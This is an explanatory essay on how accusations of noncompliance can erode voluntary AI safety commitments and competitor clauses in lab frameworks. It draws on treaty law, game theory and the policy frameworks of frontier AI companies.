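# How mutual accusations of noncompliance unravel AI safety commitments

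## What AI safety commitments are and how accusations can end them

An AI safety commitment is a promise to limit the development of artificial intelligence or to put safeguards around it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as monitoring how people use it, restricting who has access, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Companies and governments both make such promises, and many depend on someone else's. A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, and a government that restrains its laboratories worries about laboratories abroad. So each party watches whether the others keep their word. When one accuses another of breaking a promise, both may abandon their commitments, even if the accusation is false.

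### Four kinds of commitment

Several companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have published safety frameworks. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will require if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In that first version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. The policy has no legal force, and Anthropic (2026) calls it "voluntary". Some frameworks also contain competitor clauses, which let a company change its safeguards because of what a rival does.

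Companies have also made pledges jointly. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments and others, and reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

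Legislators have since built on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

The remaining kind is a treaty between states that limits how far anyone may develop AI, and it exists only as a proposal. Researchers have drafted texts under which governments would cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model and let one another check compliance.

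### Where disputes come from

A compliance dispute is a disagreement over whether a party has broken a commitment, including disagreement over what the commitment means. These disputes have three main sources, each with clear examples in older treaties.

Some noncompliance is deliberate cheating. In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the great powers agreed to limit the size of their warships. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point out that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to explain as a misreading of the treaty.

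Ambiguous wording produces a different kind of dispute. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives an example from the postwar trade rules, which forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese steel, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers agreed to limit their own sales. The United States imposed no official quota, though the producers could guess the consequences of refusing. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether the arrangement broke the rules.

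A party may also fail to comply because it is unable to. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states inherited a duty to destroy nuclear weapons, and many of them may have lacked the knowledge or the money to do it. Promises about private conduct are even harder to keep. A government that promises a 30 percent cut in sulphur dioxide has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and then make power stations and drivers obey them. Chayes and Chayes treat time as a separate factor, because large social and economic changes take years and a party halfway through one can look like a violator.

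An accuser can usually see that conduct does not match a promise, but not why. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, for example, four major AI developers agreed to open their systems to government testers before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the promised access by late April 2024. From that fact alone, an accuser cannot tell whether they had refused, had understood the promise differently, or had not yet worked out how to carry it out. The right response depends on which it was. Penalties may deter a party that is cheating, but they do not help one that lacks the means to comply, and a party that read the text differently will see them as unjust.

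### From accusation to exit

Suppose two companies have each promised not to release a model until it has safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. The first company announces that the second has released a model without these safeguards.

The second company denies the accusation. It has reason to do so whether or not it is guilty, because an admission would drive away customers and attract regulators. It may also believe its denial if the commitment is loosely worded. Chayes and Chayes observe that states are in a similar position. No court has automatic authority over them, so a state acting in good faith can maintain its reading of a treaty and try to convince the others, and a detached observer often cannot tell who is right.

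After the denial, the accuser suspects its rival of lying as well as cheating. The rival searches the accuser's record for lapses and probably finds one, since a loosely worded promise is easy to break under some interpretation. Once the rival makes its own accusation, each company has a public reason to regard the other as unreliable.

The first company then shortens its testing or drops a safeguard, and says it is only matching its rival. The rival sees a company that complained about broken promises now breaking its own, and relaxes its safeguards too. Eventually one of them declares that the commitment no longer serves any purpose, and the other has little reason to keep following it.

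All of this can happen even if the first accusation is false. The commitment itself also makes the reaction harsher, because people resent a broken promise more than the same act by someone who promised nothing. Chayes and Chayes expect that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence with no treaty against it, the United States would have responded in a limited way, perhaps by building a matching system. They argue that the same construction in violation of a treaty would have brought hostility "across the board" and damaged cooperation for a long time.

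### What the law allows an accuser

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how states may respond to a material breach, the most serious kind of treaty violation (text published by the UK foreign ministry, FCDO, 1980). A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If it has more than two, the other parties may end or suspend it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may also suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Another rule is especially important for arms control. If a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its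 own obligations without waiting for the rest.

Before ending or suspending the treaty, the accuser must notify the other parties of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If any of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they do not reach one within twelve months, either side can take most such disputes to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. During a suspension, the parties must not obstruct the treaty's resumption.

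A countermeasure is a smaller step. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, describes it as a temporary refusal to perform one's own obligations, meant to bring a violator back into compliance. The treaty stays in force, and the countermeasure may not be used as punishment. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end once the violator complies. Both states remain bound by any procedure they have agreed on for settling the dispute, so an accuser cannot suspend the forum that might test its accusation.

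In the 1970s, France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the suspension as proportionate, although the two measures were not equivalent. They also found that France had broken the agreement. That finding mattered because, according to the Commission, a state takes countermeasures "at its peril" and becomes the wrongdoer if it has misjudged the facts.

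Many arms control treaties also have a withdrawal clause, which usually lets a party leave after some months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party need not prove a violation. Chayes and Chayes note that leaving this way breaks no legal obligation, though it may weaken the wider set of rules the treaty belongs to. A treaty without such a clause is harder to leave. Under the Convention, a party may withdraw from such a treaty only if all the parties consent, or if the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply a right to withdraw. In the latter case, it must give twelve months' notice.

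### Why a voluntary pledge has nothing in between

None of these rules apply to a company's pledge. The Vienna Convention governs treaties between states. Countermeasures are responses to wrongful acts, and breaking a voluntary pledge is not a wrongful act under international law. The closest analogy is what the International Law Commission calls retorsion, meaning unfriendly conduct that violates no obligation, such as withdrawing voluntary aid. If a company drops its pledge because a rival dropped one, international law likewise does not require it to wait, to prove what the rival did, or to reinstate the pledge later.

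The Seoul commitments have the same gap. They do not define a serious violation, name a body to hear complaints, or provide for suspending the pledge while someone establishes the facts. Signatories do owe the public an explanation when they change course. A company can weaken its framework a little instead of abandoning it, but the weaker version then becomes the policy. Nothing marks it as temporary, and a finding that the rival was innocent would not restore the old version.

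A company can leave a safety commitment so easily that it may not need an accusation to do so. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause without anyone having to show that a competitor had broken its word. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

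### Management or enforcement

Scholars of international law have argued for decades about how to respond when a state fails to comply with a treaty. Chayes and Chayes represent what critics call the managerial school, which holds that states seldom violate treaties deliberately. Governments spend years negotiating treaties that suit their interests, their officials follow rules by habit, and reopening every decision takes considerable time and effort. Chayes and Chayes therefore attribute most apparent violations to ambiguity, incapacity or delay, and recommend consultation, technical help and more openness. They consider retaliation a poor tool because it risks what the political scientist Robert Axelrod called "a long echo of alternating retaliations" over lapses that may be minor. They acknowledge that their starting point is an assumption, because nobody can verify empirically how well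 states comply in general, but they argue that the rival view, that states comply only when it suits them, is no easier to prove.

Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties, but deny that this means much. They give the example of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and at fifteen in a rival district that has not reduced its support for music. She finds about as few in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her own district may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they may mostly choose ones that require little. The important measure is a treaty's depth, the difference between what it requires of a state and what that state would have done anyway.

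In a model of two countries cutting tariffs, each sets its tariffs at 100 percent if there is no treaty. Under a treaty, a country that cheats while the other complies gains for one period, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut gets deeper. To deter cheating, the other country must threaten to stop cooperating for long enough to cancel the gain. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even a threat never to cooperate again can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

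Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. Until 1978, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect, and discharges were many times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits the better design of the rules, which made violations easier to see. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

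Their argument has weaknesses. They concede that several nuclear and conventional arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement, and they can only suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system makes the depth of those cuts hard to judge. Their tariff example also leaves out honest mistakes about who cheated. Still, their warning about easy commitments applies directly to AI. A company can keep a promise to publish a framework with little sacrifice, but keeping a promise to withhold a finished model might mean giving up the product its business depends on. A good record on publishing is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would withhold a model.

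### Cause or pretext

The other debate is about whether accusations destroy agreements that would otherwise have lasted. Some think they do, because they make a party that was willing to comply afraid to do so. Others think the party had already decided to leave and needed a respectable reason. Chayes and Chayes lean towards the second view when violations are endemic, arguing that the original bargain then probably failed to reflect the parties' interests.

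A government can legally end a treaty over a material breach but not because it regrets joining, so one that has changed its mind has a motive to find a breach as a pretext. Ambiguous wording gives it the opportunity. Chayes and Chayes judge that nearly all the violations Washington accused Moscow of each year were contestable, the exception being a radar in Siberia. The accused cannot decisively refute a contestable charge.

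Motives are hard to observe, but a party's conduct gives some indication of why it left. A party that left because of the accusation should have valued the agreement beforehand and should be interested in inspections or repairs that would resolve the charge. A party that wanted a pretext to leave is more likely to have complained about the agreement's terms before it alleged violations, to revive charges it had long chosen not to pursue, and to reject remedies that would address its stated concern.

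An accusation of cheating can also be a pretext for one person and the actual reason for others to abandon the same treaty. A president may want to leave it for reasons of his own, while the legislators and allies whose support he needs would keep it unless someone shows them that the other side has cheated.

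## Why tit-for-tat breaks down when violations are misread

Game theorists study this kind of spiral with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here, cooperating means keeping a safety commitment and defecting means violating it. If both comply, each scores R = 3. If both violate, each scores P = 1. If only one violates, the violator scores T = 5 and the other party scores S = 0. Each party scores more by violating, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both comply than if both violate. Some leaders of AI companies describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma.

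In a single round, neither party has a reason to comply. If they expect to meet many times, each can base its moves on what the other has done. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which complies in the first round and then copies the other party's last move. In the 1980s Axelrod ran a tournament between 63 computer programs with these payoffs, and tit-for-tat won. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, and tit-for-tat came first in about 63 percent of the runs.

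Tit-for-tat deters cheating only if later rounds matter enough. A party that violates once and then returns to compliance gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round, when the other party retaliates (0 instead of 3). With these payoffs, the condition for tit-for-tat that Axelrod gives in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000) requires the next round to count at least two-thirds as much as the present one.

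### What a false alarm does

Unlike the programs in Axelrod's tournament, parties to a safety commitment do not see each other's moves perfectly. Suppose each party mistakes compliance for a violation with probability e, here 5 percent, but always recognises a real violation.

Suppose companies A and B both follow tit-for-tat, and A wrongly concludes that B has cheated. In the next round A retaliates while B, having seen nothing wrong, complies. B then retaliates, while A, having seen B comply, goes back to complying. From then on they take turns violating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 it would get if both complied. If another false alarm occurs during this alternation, both violate in the same round. After that neither ever stops, because each correctly sees the other violating.

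A short formula gives the general pattern. Let x be the chance that a party complies in a given round, and let g be the chance that it forgives an apparent violation by complying anyway. In the next round it complies if it saw the other party comply, which has probability (1 − e)x. It also complies if it saw an apparent violation and forgave it, which has probability g[1 − (1 − e)x]. Adding the two gives the new chance of compliance:

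x′ = g + (1 − g)(1 − e)x

Strict tit-for-tat means g = 0, so x shrinks by 5 percent every round. After 20 rounds, x is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and the chance that both parties comply in the same round is only 13 percent. Eventually x tends to zero, although neither party wanted to cheat. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent slows the decline, leaving x at 82 percent after 20 rounds, but x still tends to zero.

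Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise, or random error. This happens because nothing in the strategy repairs a mistake. If parties are as likely to mistake a violation for compliance as the reverse, some errors restore cooperation by luck, and the parties end up spending a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average score is then 2.25, however rare the errors are.

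### How much a party can afford to forgive

In the strategy game theorists call generous tit-for-tat, each party forgives a share g of apparent violations at random, so any retaliation may be the last. Compliance settles where x′ equals x, at g / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − e)]. If the parties forgive one apparent violation in three and e is 5 percent, compliance is about 91 percent. If better checking cuts e to 1 percent, it rises to about 98 percent.

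More forgiveness would raise compliance further, but it would also make cheating profitable. A party that violates once and then complies gains T − R = 2 immediately. It then loses R − S = 3 in the next round unless the other party forgives it, which happens with probability g. Cheating once is therefore unprofitable only if (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R, so g can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3.

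A party that violates in every round faces a different calculation. It scores 5 when the other forgives and 1 when the other retaliates, for an average of (1 − g)P + gT. This stays at or below R as long as g is no higher than (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2. A safe level of forgiveness has to satisfy both conditions:

g ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) credits this limit to Molander. The limit applies when errors are very rare. With 5 percent false alarms, it falls slightly, to about 31 percent, because a party that may suffer retaliation anyway has less to lose by cheating.

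The table shows the trade-off. The last two columns give a cheating party's average score per round, ignoring false alarms. A party that always complies would score 3.

| Chance of forgiving | Long-run compliance, 5% false alarms | Long-run compliance, 1% false alarms | Score from cheating every round | Score from cheating every other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1/10 | 69% | 92% | 1.40 | 2.65 |
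| 1/3 | 91% | 98% | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 95% | 99% | 3.00 | 3.25 |

At a forgiveness rate of one-third, a persistent cheat scores 2.33 a round, which is less than it would get by complying but more than twice what it would get against strict tit-for-tat. Its victim averages 0.67 a round instead of 1. Forgiveness limits the damage from false alarms but increases a party's losses when the other side really is cheating.

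In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested which strategies would survive in a population where successful ones spread. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe the experiment, which started with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. At first the strategy closest to constant defection seemed about to eliminate the rest, but then near-tit-for-tat grew at its expense. A more generous strategy, the one closest to forgiving a third of defections, eventually displaced them all, but only much later, after stricter players had reduced the number of defectors. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves also proved, for a simplified population of three strategies, that generous players can take over completely from some starting points if they do not forgive too much.

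### Tournaments with errors

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies using tournaments in which players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players who had. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn, so the exchange ends after one round. The third remedy, Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move scored well and otherwise switches. It did not do consistently well across different opponents.

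Contrition is harder to apply to misread violations. In Wu and Axelrod's setting, players make errors in carrying out their own moves, so a player can know when it has made one. A company that misreads its rival's conduct thinks its retaliation is justified, while the rival, which knows that it complied, sees an unprovoked violation. Neither sees a reason to be contrite until someone establishes what happened.

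The most cooperative players do not always do best under noise, either. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's tournament with a 1 percent chance that any move would flip, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. The winner cooperated only 61 percent of the time. But this is weak evidence against forgiveness, because the entrants wrote their programs for a tournament without errors, and many would probably have added ways to correct mistakes if they had known. Otto Borufsen's program, which already had ways to correct mistakes, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. It could break out of alternating retaliation and mutual defection, and every 25 moves it reviewed the opponent's overall record and began defecting if the opponent looked random or highly uncooperative.

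### Permanent and limited punishment

A party could also respond to a violation by never cooperating again. Axelrod notes that this threat can sustain cooperation under less favourable conditions than any other strategy can. The tariff model of Downs and colleagues also relied on it to support the deepest possible cut. But the threat works badly when parties make mistakes. If two parties check each other once per round, they make 40 checks in 20 rounds. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. If either party abandons the agreement for good at the first alarm, the agreement has the same chance of ending without anyone cheating. Even without noise, the strategy came 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament, the worst result of the 39 entries that never defected first. It never resumed cooperation with opponents that had defected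 only as an experiment.

Punishment can instead last for a fixed time. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a set period and then restrict output again.

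In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that a low price came from weak demand. They carry out the punishment anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without consequences and the cartel would collapse. Green and Porter give an example in which the chance of a false trigger is 2.5 percent a week and each punishment lasts ten weeks, so the firms have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in it. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. An outsider might have mistaken the price wars that sustained the cartel for signs that it kept failing.

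The same method works in the game above if an alarm about either party makes both suspend compliance for a fixed number of rounds. One round is too short, because a party could cheat, wait out the suspension and cheat again, averaging 3 points a round. Two rounds are enough, because the same strategy would average only 2.33, while honest parties would average about 2.67. Honest parties would spend about 16 percent of their time in suspension and do worse than under generous tit-for-tat, but far better than if compliance collapsed permanently.

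The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they all know when a punishment starts and ends, and nobody mistakes it for a new violation. AI companies lack this shared signal, so when one retaliates on private suspicion, its rival may mistake the retaliation for a new violation. To use this method, AI developers would need an inspection report or some other finding that all of them accept as the trigger, and a date on which the old safeguards return.

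### How far to believe an accusation

Forgiving at random is crude, because some accusations are much more likely to be true than others. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, is a better guide. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company is violating a commitment. Monitoring detects 80 percent of real violations and, as before, raises a false alarm in 5 percent of cases where the company is complying. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 are violations, and monitoring flags 80 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 cases where the company is complying. An accusation therefore has a 64 percent chance of being true (80 out of 125), even though monitoring wrongly flags only 5 percent of compliant cases.

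How much an observer should believe an accusation depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. After the same alarm, someone who began with a 2 percent suspicion should think the accusation 25 percent likely to be true, while someone who began at 30 percent should think it 87 percent likely. A company's allies and rivals can therefore reasonably disagree about whether it cheated. If one unresolved accusation raises everyone's suspicion, the next one will look more convincing even if the evidence is no better.

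More checking can settle many of these disagreements. If a company is initially judged 10 percent likely to be in violation, and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, an accusation is 64 percent likely to be true. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent raises that figure to 90 percent. A second alarm from an independent check as accurate as the first would instead raise it to about 97 percent. But the second check must be able to fail for different reasons, because two analysts who rely on the same misleading document provide little more evidence than one.

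### What the model leaves out

In the game, everyone knows what counts as a violation. If one company thinks a commitment to test "new models" covers every update and another thinks it covers only major releases, the first will see a violation each time the second releases a minor update without testing it. Better monitoring will not help, because the companies already agree on the facts. If each objects to the other's conduct in every round, the false-alarm rate is effectively 100 percent, and parties that forgive a third of apparent violations will comply in only a third of rounds.

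The model also assumes accusers are sincere. A party that wants to break its commitments can claim to have seen a violation and call its own conduct retaliation. This need not benefit that party, provided that the other party treats the supposed retaliation like any other violation and keeps its forgiveness below the limit. A false accusation is a bigger problem if outsiders believe it, or if the accused holds back from retaliating in the hope of proving its innocence.

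False alarms become more common with more than two parties. If five companies each watch the other four, they carry out 20 checks a round, and with a 5 percent error rate, each round has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Retaliation can also spread, because when a company weakens its own safeguards in response to one suspected rival, the other three companies, which did nothing wrong, see the change and may retaliate too.

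The game has no lasting leads, and this could be its most important omission for AI. A party that forgives a real violation loses a few points and can retaliate in the next round. An AI developer might fear that a rival who cheats once will gain an irreversible advantage, perhaps because the forbidden model speeds up the rival's own research. Retaliation would then come too late to deter cheating. In the formula, a larger reward for cheating raises T, which quickly lowers the limit on forgiveness. Raising T from 5 to 5.5 cuts the limit from one-third to one-sixth. At 6 the limit is zero, and above 6 even certain retaliation in the next round does not deter a one-time violation.

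The danger also lowers the amount of evidence an accuser needs. If overlooking a real violation would do 20 times as much harm as retaliating against an innocent party, retaliation is worthwhile whenever the accusation has more than about a 5 percent chance of being true. By that standard, a company should act on almost any suspicion.

This is a serious objection to forgiveness, but it assumes that retaliating against an innocent rival is a small and recoverable mistake. If retaliating means dropping a safeguard, and the unsafeguarded model then causes a disaster, that mistake is irreversible too. The ratio could then be much lower than 20 to 1, or even reversed. A company can also respond without retaliating, by keeping its safeguards while it demands an inspection and prepares to resume the work it had given up. Whether it can safely wait depends on how long the inspection takes compared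 with how long a rival needs to turn a violation into a permanent lead. Waiting carries little risk if the inspection takes two weeks and the lead takes a year, but if a few weeks are enough to make the lead permanent, proof may come too late to be useful.

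## Company policies that let safeguards fall when a rival's are weaker

Several AI companies have safety frameworks with competitor clauses that let a company lower its safeguards if a rival has a similar model with weaker ones. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that the rival need not have broken a promise or even made one. A company that uses its clause does not break its own commitments, because the clause is part of the framework.

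By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), counted at least six that explicitly or implicitly compared their own models with competitors': Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

### How the clauses spread

Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments.

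In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much wider clause, which no longer required an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. A forecast about a rival could therefore be enough to trigger the exception. Anthropic reasoned that in such a case it would add little to the risk itself. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

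OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025, with stricter conditions than Anthropic's. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with high or critical capability in an area OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

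Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but the new version still allows it to lower the security around a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools people already have, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond existing research and tools, which may include other models. Under rules like these, a rival's release can move a model below the threshold before the company has put any safeguard in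 place, so outsiders don't see a safeguard being removed.

These clauses lack the limits that international law places on countermeasures. As Williams and colleagues quote them, neither Anthropic's 2024 clause nor OpenAI's requires the company to ask the rival for an explanation or to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

### Why a company would want one

These clauses rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. Absolute risk is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare, so a comparison is often more practical. The baseline might be a person working without AI, the models available in some earlier year, or the company's own previous model. Williams and colleagues think such comparisons are sensible in general, but they worry about using a competitor's model as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let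 it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Still, the reasoning is somewhat persuasive when the danger is deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company's refusal may protect nobody, and safeguards take time and money. Biosecurity researchers occasionally make the same argument, that one more laboratory working with a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

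Competition is another motive. The heads of AI companies describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if the others did but none can do so alone without losing ground. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow development without regulators' involvement. Anthropic's chief executive later warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

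Restraint may disadvantage a company less than this suggests. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can help a company attract customers and staff and prepare for future regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei says that after a few such messages the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a company that keeps its safeguards while a rival does not will score better than the 0 it gets in the standard game, and has less need of a competitor clause.

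Amodei's evidence is an executive's account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that some job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, even as it tries to lead by example. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate, so he doubts that its example is worth the extra speed, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

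### What a company has to judge

Before lowering a safeguard, a company has to estimate how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how the change would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how companies would make any of these estimates.

Companies find it difficult to assess the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections although it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic had full access to that model, but for a rival's it might have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Joint evaluations, which companies have sometimes carried out, would help. When the evidence is uncertain, a company that assumes its own model is dangerous will add safeguards, but one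 that assumes a rival's model is dangerous may find a reason to remove them.

A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. The rival may keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and an outsider who tests the finished model may miss measures taken before release. Two companies can also achieve similar protection by different techniques, so a rival that lacks a familiar safeguard may still be well protected. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. A company that misjudges a rival's safeguards is more likely to underestimate them, and it will then lower its own in response to a weakness that does not exist.

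How much total risk rises when a company matches a rival's weaker safeguards depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, weakening a second model's safeguards adds no risk only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. For example, an attacker might use a famous model because they have never heard of the less protected one.

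Accidents increase with the number of people exposed, so each company that drops its safeguards adds to the harm. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, each of which causes one unit of expected harm with safeguards and ten without. If the only danger is a well-informed attacker who always picks the least protected model, total harm rises from 1 to 10 when one company drops its safeguards and stays at 10 if others follow. If the danger is bad medical advice to ordinary users, the harms from all five models add up, so the total rises from 5 to 14 when one company drops its safeguards and to 50 when they all do.

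The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of risky models. If each model has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, five models have a combined chance of about 4.9 percent. Escaped models might also interact and make one another more dangerous.

A company that got each of the three judgments right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Its mistakes would also lean in one direction, because companies are prone to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and commercial pressure favours whichever answer lets them release sooner.

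OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should prevent a spiral if both companies keep such a promise and measure each other's safeguards accurately. Only the better protected company could then reduce its safeguards, and it would have to stop before it reached the other's level. But if each underestimates the other's safeguards, both can keep lowering their own. Suppose both start with safeguards worth 100 points, each sees the other's as 10 percent weaker than they are, and each drops to one point above what it sees. The first company sees 90 and drops to 91. The second sees about 82 and drops to 83. After two more moves they stand at about 76 and 69, and each believes it has stayed ahead throughout. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the rival reveals enough to confirm anything.

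### One defector, or many small steps

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which competitor clauses could erode standards even if every company judged its rivals perfectly.

In one scenario, clauses that let a company lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker cause a sudden collapse. Each company compares itself with the weakest, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone, and a single defector could lead the others to lower their safeguards for fear of losing ground. The clauses permit this response but don't require it, so a company could let some lapses pass, as in generous tit-for-tat. But none of them requires such leniency, and a company that keeps its safeguards while competitors cut their costs will have to keep explaining why to its investors.

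The other is gradual. Suppose five companies take turns to relax a safeguard, each accepting an increase of 5 percent in total risk, which it considers small. Each measures the increase from the level it finds:

100 → 105 → 110.3 → 115.8 → 121.6 → 127.6

No company has accepted an increase of more than 5 percent, yet risk has risen by almost 28 percent. After three such rounds, it has more than doubled, from 100 to 208. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this "risk creep". Requiring every company to measure from the original 100 would prevent it, because the first to move would use up the whole 5 percent. The companies would then need someone to track the total and decide who could use the allowance, and the frameworks provide for neither.

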